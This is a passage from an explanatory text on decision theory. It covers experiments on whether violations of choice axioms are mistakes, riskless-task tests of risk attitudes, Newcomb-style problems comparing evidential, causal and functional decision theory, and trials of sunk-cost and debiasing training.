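| Average share of a subject's violations corrected to fit the rule | 71% | 17% | 21% | 7% |

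Half of the online participants accepted a rule that would require them, after picking A from A, B and C, to pick B when C is no longer available. Hardly anyone can want that, so many participants probably hadn't understood the rule. The low rate of correction may therefore be due to inattention as much as to indifference to the axiom.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms and often fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. Independence, branch independence and dominance all involved mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. But Bayle and colleagues also conclude that people who violate Independence are better understood as rejecting it. These explanations conflict, because someone who hasn't seen that a choice violates an axiom hasn't decided against the axiom. An experimenter who sees only that the person didn't change the choice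 can't tell which explanation is true.

### Are most violations intentional?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran it in Bonn and based their main results on 237 subjects. They tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They did not test Independence itself, but the Allais choices also violate branch independence, because replacing the shared 89% chance of $500,000 in Gambles 1 and 2 with an 89% chance of nothing produces Gambles 3 and 4.

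They counted a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up wanting to follow the axiom and had changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the subject ended up not wanting to follow the axiom and still violated it. With four axioms per subject, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them the subject never violated the axiom, and in another 16% the behaviour was too mixed to classify. In the remaining 25%, about 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

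More than half of the subjects did not fit any category across all four axioms. Of those who did, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% made only mistakes, and 52% violated axioms only intentionally.

Herweg and colleagues' subjects wanted the axioms only 61% of the time, and only 40% wanted branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Several changes to the experiment might explain the difference. Herweg and colleagues left out the reversed and meaningless rules, which could have made the axioms look attractive by comparison in Ohio. They also called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule and explained some of the axioms more precisely.

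They also changed the revision stage. Subjects in Ohio saw each conflict on its own, while subjects in Bonn saw all their choices relating to an axiom at once, including the ones consistent with it, and could revise them together. Someone who has violated an axiom twice might take this as a sign that they don't believe in it.

A further change was to show how the lotteries' prizes lined up, which can give people a reason to violate an axiom. One pair looked like this:

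| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance, so Lottery 1 is better by dominance. Yet someone who picks Lottery 1 may get nothing when Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting that outcome has a reason to pick Lottery 2.

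Nielsen and Rehbeck had asked subjects about violating an axiom only if they had first accepted it. Herweg and colleagues asked everyone, because people who never wanted to follow an axiom are the most likely to violate it on purpose. They tested how much this mattered by leaving out the subjects who had not accepted the axiom. They also gave the lotteries to another 112 subjects in the simpler Ohio format, which does not show how the prizes line up.

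| Share of clear violations that were intentional | Main analysis | Only subjects who first wanted the axiom | Simpler format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% | 83.3% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% | 71.4% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% | 86.5% |

The format made little difference to these shares, except that nobody chose the dominated lottery when the better chances were easy to see. Changing which people were included lowered the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, so much of the disagreement between the two studies is about which people to count. Nobody has tested the reversed rules, the wording and the joint revisions separately, so any of these could explain the rest of the disagreement.

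Including everyone is a problem because a subject who turned down an axiom at the start, violated it, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything counts as violating it intentionally, while a violation counts as a mistake only if the subject does something. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the subject had turned down the axiom at the start. Some of these subjects surely meant to reject it, but Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people may also turn down an axiom because they enjoy making their own choices or expect to follow it without help.

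On the other hand, asking only people who accepted the axiom leaves out the people most likely to oppose it. Neither 47% nor 70% is a good estimate of how often violations in general are mistakes or intentional. Both research teams also picked lotteries likely to produce violations, so their figures don't apply to choices made outside the laboratory.

### Riskless tasks of the same form

All of these experimenters had to ask people what they wanted, because two people can reasonably choose different lotteries. The economist Ryan Oprea instead looked for errors in tasks that have a right answer. A bag might hold 80 tickets worth $30 each and 20 worth nothing. In a risky task, someone draws one ticket and receives its value. In the matching riskless task, they receive the average value of all the tickets, $24, for certain. Anyone who wants more money but chooses $23 over the bag in the riskless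 task has made an error.

In experiments Oprea published in 2024, people valuing riskless options made errors that resembled the patterns in their risky choices, including those that prospect theory describes. Attitudes to risk can't explain errors in riskless tasks, so he concluded that the risky choices probably come from the same difficulty in working out what complicated options are worth. If so, theories that treat these patterns as preferences are a poor guide to people's welfare.

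Whether errors in the riskless task cast doubt on people's risky choices depends on why the two sets of choices look alike. People might use the same crude shortcut in both tasks, in which case their risky choices are suspect. Or they might mistake the riskless bag for a gamble and apply their ordinary dislike of risk to it. In that case the riskless choices are errors, but they aren't evidence of a problem with the risky ones.

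### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared Oprea's method with two others in experiments with over 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. They looked for improvable choices, which are choices that perfect reasoning would change. These include more than mistakes in Nielsen and Rehbeck's sense, because people may still defend a choice that could be improved.

They studied two patterns. The first is caution when little is at stake. For example, many people would rather have $23 for certain than an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The second is the common ratio effect, seen earlier in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with $30 and $45. When both chances in the $23 and $30 example are cut to a fifth, leaving a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30, fewer people choose the safer option, contrary to Independence.

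The certain amount was $1 above the gamble's average return in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore choose the certain amount half the time. In the matching riskless tasks, subjects chose between two certain amounts and had to multiply to work out at least one of them.

One test for improvable choices is whether the person understands the options. Bernheim and colleagues had subjects fill in a table with the probability and size of each prize, then compared choices where the table was correct with choices where it was incorrect. Another test is whether people feel confident in their choices, on the theory that someone who doubts a choice may have made it badly. Subjects rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The third test is Oprea's comparison with riskless tasks.

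| Test | Choices compared | Chose the safe option | Common ratio effect, in percentage points | What it seems to imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct table / incorrect table | 75% / 67% | 15 / 8 | The patterns don't come from misunderstanding |
| Confidence | 50 or more / below 50 | 78% / 43% | 19 / −15 | People who lack the patterns are making errors |
| Comparison with riskless tasks | Risky / riskless | 76% / 64% | 17 / 14 | The patterns are errors |

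We would advise the same people to be more cautious if we trusted the confidence ratings and less cautious if we trusted the comparison with riskless tasks.

To find out what the ratings meant, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people why they had been less than fully confident. They offered eight reasons, with an example of each, and tested whether people could tell the reasons apart. For half of the risky choices, the most important reason, sometimes tied with another, was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that imply a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, ranked first for only 22%. So people who choose a gamble report less confidence because they might lose, even if they are quite sure they want to gamble. Asking more clearly whether the choice was the best one, given the person's preferences and information, did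 not solve the problem.

The confusion described above affected the comparison with riskless tasks. When subjects filled in a table before each choice, they described 23% of the riskless tasks incorrectly, usually by describing at least one option as a gamble. In the riskless tasks they took to be risky, they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, and the common ratio effect was 23 points. In the other riskless tasks, they chose it 53% of the time and the effect was 4 points, close to what perfect calculation would produce.

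These tasks may have been too easy, because the screen already showed the multiplication subjects had to do. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 1,200 people, in which the risky and riskless tasks used identical pictures, as Oprea's had. Each person did one block of each kind of task, in random order. When the instructions included reminders that a riskless task involved no risk, people who started with the riskless tasks chose the "safe" option in 53% of them, and the common ratio effect was only 2 points. People who started with the risky tasks chose the safe option 76% of the time and showed an effect of 10 points. Those who started with the riskless tasks still made errors in 27% of them, but these errors no longer showed much bias towards caution.

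Banki and colleagues made a similar criticism of Oprea's interpretation. They found that the patterns in his riskless tasks came mostly from people who had got questions about the instructions wrong. Oprea replied in 2025 that such people may be inattentive and use shortcuts in every task, and that the feedback on their answers should have cleared up any confusion.

If his first point were right, people who had answered every question correctly should show weaker patterns in the risky tasks too. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiments they showed slightly stronger ones, although Oprea had found somewhat weaker ones in his own data. Their main experiment also produced evidence against his second point, because people who had wrongly answered questions about the riskless tasks often misdescribed those tasks later, despite the feedback.

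These results make it unlikely that caution in small gambles is mostly the same error people make in riskless tasks, but they don't prove that the caution is sensible. In about a quarter of the errors in riskless tasks, subjects described both amounts correctly and then chose the smaller one, so even the test of understanding, the most reliable test, missed them. Risky choices leave more room for such failures.

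### When to call a choice an error

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. A person can feel unsure about a lottery they understand perfectly, or sure about one they have misread. They can also reject an axiom in general but follow it in a particular case. No test directly shows what the person would choose with perfect reasoning, so researchers need an assumption to infer from any of them whether a choice was a mistake.

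In riskless tasks, we can safely call choosing the smaller amount an error because we assume only that people prefer more money to less. To call violations of transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives errors, we have to assume that people judge better after reconsidering. The evidence supports this for many people, who wanted to follow the axiom beforehand and revised their choices to fit it more readily than to fit its reverse.

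Nobody has comparable evidence about the Allais choices or the common ratio effect. Some people abandon these patterns when they hear Savage's argument, but others adopt the Allais pattern when they hear the case for it. Bernheim and colleagues argue that it is worse to label a good choice an error than to miss a bad one, because governments and advisers use such labels to justify overruling people. By that standard, an adviser shouldn't correct someone who picks Gambles 1 and 4, but can show them Savage's table and both arguments and let them choose again.

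## Thought experiments and the authority of intuitive verdicts

Savage gave up his first answer to Allais's gambles because it conflicted with a principle. Philosophers often do the opposite and reject a principle because it conflicts with their answer to a case. They imagine a decision problem, work out which act a theory recommends, and compare it with their verdict intuition, which is a strong sense of which act is right in that case before anyone has given a reason. If the two differ, they count the case as evidence against the theory. Hansson used the gas leak in this way to argue against minimising expected deaths.

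Imagined cases are useful because they can separate things that usually go together. An operation that will probably cure a patient is also good evidence that the patient will recover, so the patient need not ask whether causing recovery or being evidence of it makes the operation worth choosing. In the most discussed cases in decision theory, an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

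The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice and left. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty.

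| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, the agent weighs each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(outcome of a in s)

Let q be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act the agent chooses, and let dollars stand for utility. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q, and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), so the agent should take one box if q is above 0.5005. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor is right 99% of the time, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000.

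Under causal decision theory, the agent weighs only what her act would cause. Nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If she thinks that box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, even if the predictor is never wrong.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes another way to put the causal argument. Suppose the agent has a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever the friend saw, she would advise taking both boxes. The agent doesn't need such a friend, because she already knows what the friend would advise.

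### The smoking lesion and the copy

If one-boxing seems right, evidential theory looks better than causal theory. The smoking lesion, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, seems to favour causal theory. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes some people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal cancer, compared with 1% for people without the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

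Suppose the agent would put her probability of having the lesion at 0.8 if she chose to smoke and at 0.2 if she refrained. Her probability of avoiding cancer would be 0.206 if she smoked and 0.794 if she didn't. By the evidential formula, smoking is worth $207,000 and refraining $794,000, so she should refrain. But her choice has no effect on whether she has the lesion. Most philosophers who discuss the case think she should smoke, as causal theory recommends.

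Ellery Eells defends evidential theory by arguing that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. An agent who has already noticed that desire learns nothing more about her lesion from the act, so the evidence no longer counts against smoking. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential theorist who uses this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and so gives up the verdict that made the theory attractive to one-boxers.

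A third case is a prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of oneself. The agent and her copy cannot communicate, but they reason in the same way.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are essentially the same. Causal theorists defect, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. Evidential theorists cooperate, because an agent who cooperates can expect her copy to have cooperated too. Many people feel strongly that they should cooperate with an exact copy, though Schwarz thinks neither answer is obviously wrong.

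Someone who would smoke in the smoking lesion problem and cooperate with a copy of herself in the prisoner's dilemma disagrees with evidential decision theory about the first case and causal decision theory about the second. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that an agent can't consistently one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke. In both problems, something beyond her control determines whether she gets $1 million, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000.

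Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, is convinced that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks another case counts against causal theory. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes always contain $100 between them, so whatever she believes about the prediction, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. Taking the envelope is therefore never permissible under causal theory, even though whichever box she takes will probably be empty.

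Spencer provisionally accepts both verdicts and concludes that the quantity one should maximise varies with the occasion. He grants that a defender of either theory could instead reject the verdict that counts against it. Which theory one chooses then depends on which verdicts one is willing to give up.

### Functional decision theory and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which lets an agent take one box, smoke and cooperate with her copy. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever something runs or accurately models that procedure. They compare her and her copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If the agent supposes that her procedure leads to cooperation, she must suppose the same of her copy. The predictor in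 Newcomb's problem has modelled her reasoning, so the forecast also depends on her procedure. The lesion does not model her reasoning, so she can smoke.

To show that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal theorist two binding contracts. She would sign a contract to one-box if it were offered before the prediction, because signing makes the million more likely. She would refuse a contract to give up smoking, even before any cancer develops, because it would do nothing for her health. This is a good answer to the claim that the two problems are exactly alike. But the first contract affects the prediction, so a causal theorist can accept the argument and still take both boxes if she hasn't signed.

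What functional decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem depends heavily on how the predictor works. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She doesn't run anything like the agent's decision procedure, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory favours taking one box even if she is right only slightly more than half the time. People who favour one-boxing don't usually ask first how the predictor makes her forecasts.

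What the agent has to suppose is also puzzling. If her procedure is a fixed mathematical function, supposing that it gives a different output is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that most people don't know which procedure they use, so they can suppose that they use a different one, which is possible. The puzzle remains for an agent who knows her procedure exactly, as a machine with access to its own code might. Kocurek reports that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later defence of functional decision theory, also admit that the theory needs a better account of such suppositions.

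MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but taking it will set off a bomb that burns her to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her choice and put the bomb there only because the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

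Causal and evidential theorists would go right and pay the $100, while a functional theorist would go left and take the bomb. Before the prediction is made, a policy of going left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of leading to death, while a policy of going right will almost certainly cost $100. Going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks that on any plausible theory, an agent who is certain what each act would lead to should choose the one with the best result.

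Abram Demski, who defends a closely related theory, replied that the description of the case includes the chance that the box would have been empty, so we should judge policies by the probabilities that held before the agent looked. MacAskill objected that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should eat the hummus. Demski answered that "eat whichever you turn out to like" was also the best policy by her earlier expectations.

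That resolves the sandwich case, but the bomb would still kill the agent. Another reader pointed out that the bomb case does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, the real agent can take the right-hand box when she sees a bomb without affecting the prediction, and Demski's kind of theory would recommend doing so. The objection therefore works only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. In that version, followers of functional decision theory must accept a recommendation that many others find absurd.

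| Case | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Dilemma with a copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Bomb | Pay $100 | Pay $100 | Take the bomb |

### How philosophers divide

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 2,000 philosophers on many questions, including Newcomb's problem (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Of the 1,071 who answered this question, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 31% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Respondents could endorse more than one answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

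Specialists are less divided over Newcomb's problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis of the same data, reports that of 48 decision theorists, 73% favour taking two boxes and 21% favour taking one. This may be because they know the arguments better. But people who find causal reasoning natural may also be more likely to specialise in decision theory, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

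People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes followed evidential theory. He asked about a version in which both boxes are transparent. The agent can see whether the million is there, so her choice is no longer evidence about it, and an evidential theorist takes both boxes. After some discussion, many of the students agreed that their reasoning supported leaving the $1,000 even then. They were thinking about the benefits of being committed to one box, so it would have been a mistake to count their original answers as support for evidential theory.

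### Whether a verdict can justify a theory

Few philosophers treat verdicts as infallible. The usual method is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous. Philosophers start with verdicts about cases and with general principles, and where these conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Savage, for example, gave up a verdict to keep the sure-thing principle, while Spencer gives up causal decision theory to keep a verdict about the envelope. In the PhilPapers survey, 49% of philosophers considered intuition-based philosophy useful or important, while 29% leaned against it.

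Critics object that even reflective equilibrium gives verdicts too much authority. To judge that one should cooperate with the copy is to judge that the reasons for cooperating are decisive. If that judgement is justified, those reasons justify it, so adding the judgement as further support would count them twice. A patient might feel sure about having an operation and then set its chance of success at 0.8 because that number makes the operation come out ahead. This is backwards, because the chance of success is supposed to support the decision. On this view, someone who adopts a theory because it gives the right verdicts makes the same error. Verdicts can still help people discover reasons, but each reason has to be convincing by itself.

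In the copy case, there are at least two possible reasons for the verdict that the agent should cooperate. One is that her cooperating is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates. But anyone who accepts this has to explain why similar evidence doesn't matter in the smoking lesion case, where refraining from smoking seems like an attempt to get good news without changing anything. The other is that the agent is in some sense the procedure that she and her copy share, so she settles both choices. If someone believes this claim about what a person is only because it implies that they should cooperate, they have no independent support for it.

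The criticism is persuasive here. We can't use the verdict to choose between evidential and functional theory, since both recommend cooperating. The verdict isn't enough to refute causal theory either. The causal theorist also has a simple reason, that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does, and anyone who rejects that reason has to say what is wrong with it.

Pascal's mugging tests the criticism on a case where almost everyone agrees. Suppose a stranger proves that everything he says is true. He asks for $5,000 that would otherwise save one child's life. In return he will draw one of a trillion tickets and save ten trillion people if it is the winning one. Paying him saves ten lives on average. Anyone who values lives in proportion to their number and maximises expected utility should pay, but most people feel sure that they shouldn't.

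The agent can avoid paying the stranger by capping her utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a billion lives, the stranger's offer is worth at most a thousandth of a life. But to defend the cap, she must believe that, beyond some point, saving trillions more people adds almost nothing. That conflicts with counting every life equally, as the coastguard did in choosing the ferry. The agent may want to refuse the stranger without valuing lives the way the cap implies.

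Another way is to give small probabilities less weight, as Buchak's theory permits. With r(p) = p², the mugger's offer is worth far less than one life. But under the same function, the patient discussed earlier should refuse an operation with a 0.8 chance of success. An agent who adopts the function because of the mugger must also use it for medical decisions, or find a reason to use a different one there.

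The verdict may also come from ordinary life. Real strangers who make such offers are lying, and paying them would encourage others to try the same thing. These are good reasons to refuse, but the story excludes the first and may exclude the second. People may still be influenced by them, much as Baron thinks people apply moral rules in cases where the rules no longer serve their purpose.

Defenders of intuitive verdicts can reply that a strong intuition may reflect reasons nobody has yet put into words. Someone shown a proof that 1 equals 2 knows that it contains an error before finding it. Similarly, a person might be right to refuse Pascal's mugger without being able to say which assumption is false in the calculation that favors paying.

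This is a serious reply because it treats the verdict as evidence about reasons, rather than as a reason in itself. But evidence can be good or bad. We know independently that 1 does not equal 2, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about mugging cases, and nobody has had enough practice with exact copies or near-perfect predictors to learn from their errors. Verdicts about familiar kinds of choice deserve more trust. If people have looked hard for the reasons behind a verdict and found none that they accept, the strength of the verdict alone is weak evidence that better reasons exist.

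People disagree about reasons too. MacAskill's requirement that an agent choose the best result when she is certain of the outcomes seems compelling without any story about bombs, but defenders of functional theory reject it. Critics of verdicts can say that some reasons need no further support, but they can't expect everyone to find the same ones compelling. Arguing about reasons still has an advantage over trading verdicts, because it shows what else a person must accept. The case of the patient's operation, for example, does this for anyone tempted to discount the mugger's small probability.

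### Which theory wins?

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by their results. If 100 people take one box in Newcomb's problem and 100 take both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the one-boxers will leave with about $99 million in total and the two-boxers with about $1.1 million. One-boxers therefore question the use of being rational if it leaves people poorer.

Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) uses the version with transparent boxes. Those who leave the $1,000 usually end up with a million, but only because they usually find the million in the box, and every one of them could have had $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that one can invent a predictor who rewards any rule, even choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They say Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor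 pays for the choice she expects, however the agent reaches it. That makes the problem fairer than the alphabet case, but it doesn't show that one-boxers chose better once the contents of the boxes were fixed.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the riches of evidential theorists don't vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise. But before anyone can say which theory succeeds across a range of problems, they need a way to keep score, and different ways give different winners:

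| What the score compares | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average results of the people who choose each act | One box | Refrain | Evidential |
| Results of each act, with the money or the lesion held fixed | Both boxes | Smoke | Causal |
| Average results of agents given different procedures before the prediction | One box | Smoke | Functional |

In the lesion case, people who refrain do better on average, since most of them don't have the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares don't count this in favor of refraining, because refraining doesn't make anyone healthier. Two-boxers likewise object that one-boxing doesn't make anyone richer, even though one-boxers end up with more money on average. Anyone who accepts this objection in the lesion case but rejects it in Newcomb's problem must already think that a prediction depends on the agent's choice in a way that a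 lesion does not.

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that "winning" gives very little guidance. A modest standard, such as avoiding sure losses, as in money pumps, allows many different policies. A more demanding standard needs assumptions that people who disagree about rationality will not share. In the discussion of the paper, they add that what it means to perform better under uncertainty is the question a decision theory has to answer.

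Demski defines the best policy precisely, as the one with the highest expected utility by the agent's probabilities before she learns anything about her situation. But this standard doesn't settle the dispute, because someone who thinks the bomb should change the agent's mind will reject the standard too. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would be pleased to hear that their daughter follows functional decision theory, since its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, because her parents would hope she followed another theory if people burned functional decision theorists at the stake.

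The theories largely agree about what to do before the prediction is made. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind herself to one-boxing at that stage should do so. MacAskill likewise thinks causal theorists can recommend becoming a cooperative person, because others respond to one's character, while still calling defection the right act in a single dilemma. The theories still disagree about what someone should do if she has made no commitment and is already in front of the boxes.

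Such situations may be rare. Schwarz reports that Arif Ahmed, who wrote a book defending evidential theory, accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems. The patient deciding about an operation does not face a Newcomb problem, because choosing the operation is no evidence about whether it would succeed, and nobody has based a prediction on the choice. All three theories therefore recommend the operation.

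## Trials of training and decision aids

Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists give the same advice about most everyday choices, such as to ignore money that can't be recovered. Trials can test whether people learn to follow this advice and whether they choose better as a result. The second is harder to establish because researchers can easily check answers against a rule but seldom find out how people's real decisions turned out.

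### The sunk-cost rule

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and can't get back. Tan and Yates (1995) discuss a problem about sunk costs that Arkes and Blumer used in 1985. Someone buys a $100 ticket for a ski weekend in Michigan and later a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin, which they expect to enjoy more. They then notice that both trips are on the same weekend and that neither ticket is refundable. Suppose the weekends are worth $120 and $160 to them:

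| Trip | Value of the weekend | Spent on both tickets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $120 | $150 | −$30 |
| Wisconsin | $160 | $150 | +$10 |

The $150 appears in both rows, so it can't affect which trip is better. Someone who goes to Michigan to avoid wasting the more expensive ticket gives up $40 of enjoyment and wastes the other ticket.

Under the rule, it can still make sense to finish a project that has cost too much. Suppose a city has spent $8 million on a bridge that will be worth only $5 million. Finishing it costs another $2 million, for a net gain of $3 million from now on. A ferry service worth $6 million would cost $4 million, for a net gain of $2 million. The city should finish the bridge, because its past spending has reduced what it still has to pay.

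The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many supposed examples of the sunk cost fallacy are sensible. For example, switching projects can be expensive, and people learn more from a project if they finish it. Someone who is always too optimistic about new projects, and always moves to the most promising one, may never finish anything. But these are all future effects, so an agent who follows the rule of ignoring sunk costs can take them into account. The examples are therefore a better argument against assuming that anyone who persists with a costly project has broken the rule than against the rule itself.

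*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports a case that is harder to excuse. Subjects worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that dominated it, but 23% kept the one they had earned. The endowment effect, a tendency to value things more because one owns them, explained only about a third of this.

### Teaching people to compare costs and benefits

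In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life* (1990), Richard Larrick, James Morgan and Richard Nisbett tested whether people can learn cost-benefit rules. They studied people who already had extensive formal training, and beginners randomly assigned to brief training. In both groups, training affected how people reasoned and what they reported doing.

In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett describes training that taught college students the sunk-cost rule and the opportunity-cost rule in less than an hour. Under the opportunity-cost rule, people should not pursue an option when another is likely to bring more benefit at a lower cost. In one of his examples, someone has a ticket to a basketball game in a nearby city, but the star is not playing, the opposing team is weak, and it has started to snow. The ticket is paid for either way, so its owner should go only if going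 would be better than staying at home.

Two weeks later, the researchers contacted the students again, posing as opinion pollsters, and asked questions that looked nothing like the ones in the training. The trained students followed the rules more often than untrained ones. The disguise makes it unlikely that they were just trying to please a teacher. But the researchers measured improvement by whether students gave the answers the rules require, and students who say they would walk out of a bad film may not actually do so.

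*Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) says that when training does reduce a bias, the reduction is usually modest. For sunk costs, the reduction typically lasts a few weeks.

More teaching isn't always more effective. According to Nisbett, undergraduates who had taken one economics course used the rules no more than those who had taken none, although economics professors used them more than professors of biology or the humanities. A course in formal logic did not improve students' everyday reasoning with "if" statements. But a short session on the law of large numbers helped people with problems such as choosing a college. For example, a student who disliked a college after a one-day visit should usually give more weight to the opinion of friends who have studied there and like it, because they have seen much more of it. Nisbett thinks statistics is easier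 to teach because people already have a rough intuitive grasp of it.

Nisbett also argues that people who use cost–benefit rules are better off. Professors who use them regularly get higher salaries and bigger raises, and students who use them more get better grades, even after accounting for their test scores. But nobody assigned these people to use the rules. Nisbett himself warns about this kind of evidence with the example of a weight-loss club where the 81 of 138 members who stayed for three months lost an average of 9.7 pounds. Those who stayed may have been the ones who were going to lose weight anyway. Similarly, careful planners may both use cost–benefit rules and get good grades, even if the rules have little effect on the grades.

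### Training against biases

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) report two experiments, funded by a US government research agency, on training for intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned members of the public in Pittsburgh to play an educational computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. Both explained three biases and how to avoid them, but only the game gave people practice and feedback on their answers.

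The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others), and explaining people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation. The second covered three other biases, including anchoring, in which the first number someone considers influences their estimate too much. Participants took tests before the training, right after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. They scored from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 on each test. The effect size d compares the average change with how much scores vary.

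| Training | Reduction in bias right after | d | Reduction at follow-up | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46% | 1.68 | 35% (8 weeks) | 1.11 |
| Experiment 1, video | 19% | 0.69 | 20% (8 weeks) | 0.66 |
| Experiment 2, game | 32% | 1.74 | 24% (12 weeks) | 1.16 |
| Experiment 2, video | 26% | 1.75 | 19% (12 weeks) | 1.07 |

These effects are large, but there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tests. About a fifth of the people who completed the laboratory session had no usable follow-up data. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game worked better right after training in both experiments, but in the second, its advantage was no longer statistically significant by the 12-week follow-up.

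The first game taught people to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the tests also covered three forms it hadn't taught. Eight weeks later, players had improved on both the taught forms (d = 0.24) and the untaught ones (d = 0.65), so they hadn't just memorised answers to one kind of problem.

Right after the first experiment's training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising biases and telling them apart than people who had played the game, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59. But the players had reduced their own biases much more.

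### A test in a business school

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training affected a decision that people didn't know was a test. Graduate students at the business school HEC Paris signed up for sessions with the first game. Between 6 and 49 days after the sessions began, they solved a business case in one of their regular classes, with different staff and no mention of the game. Some had played the game by then and others had not.

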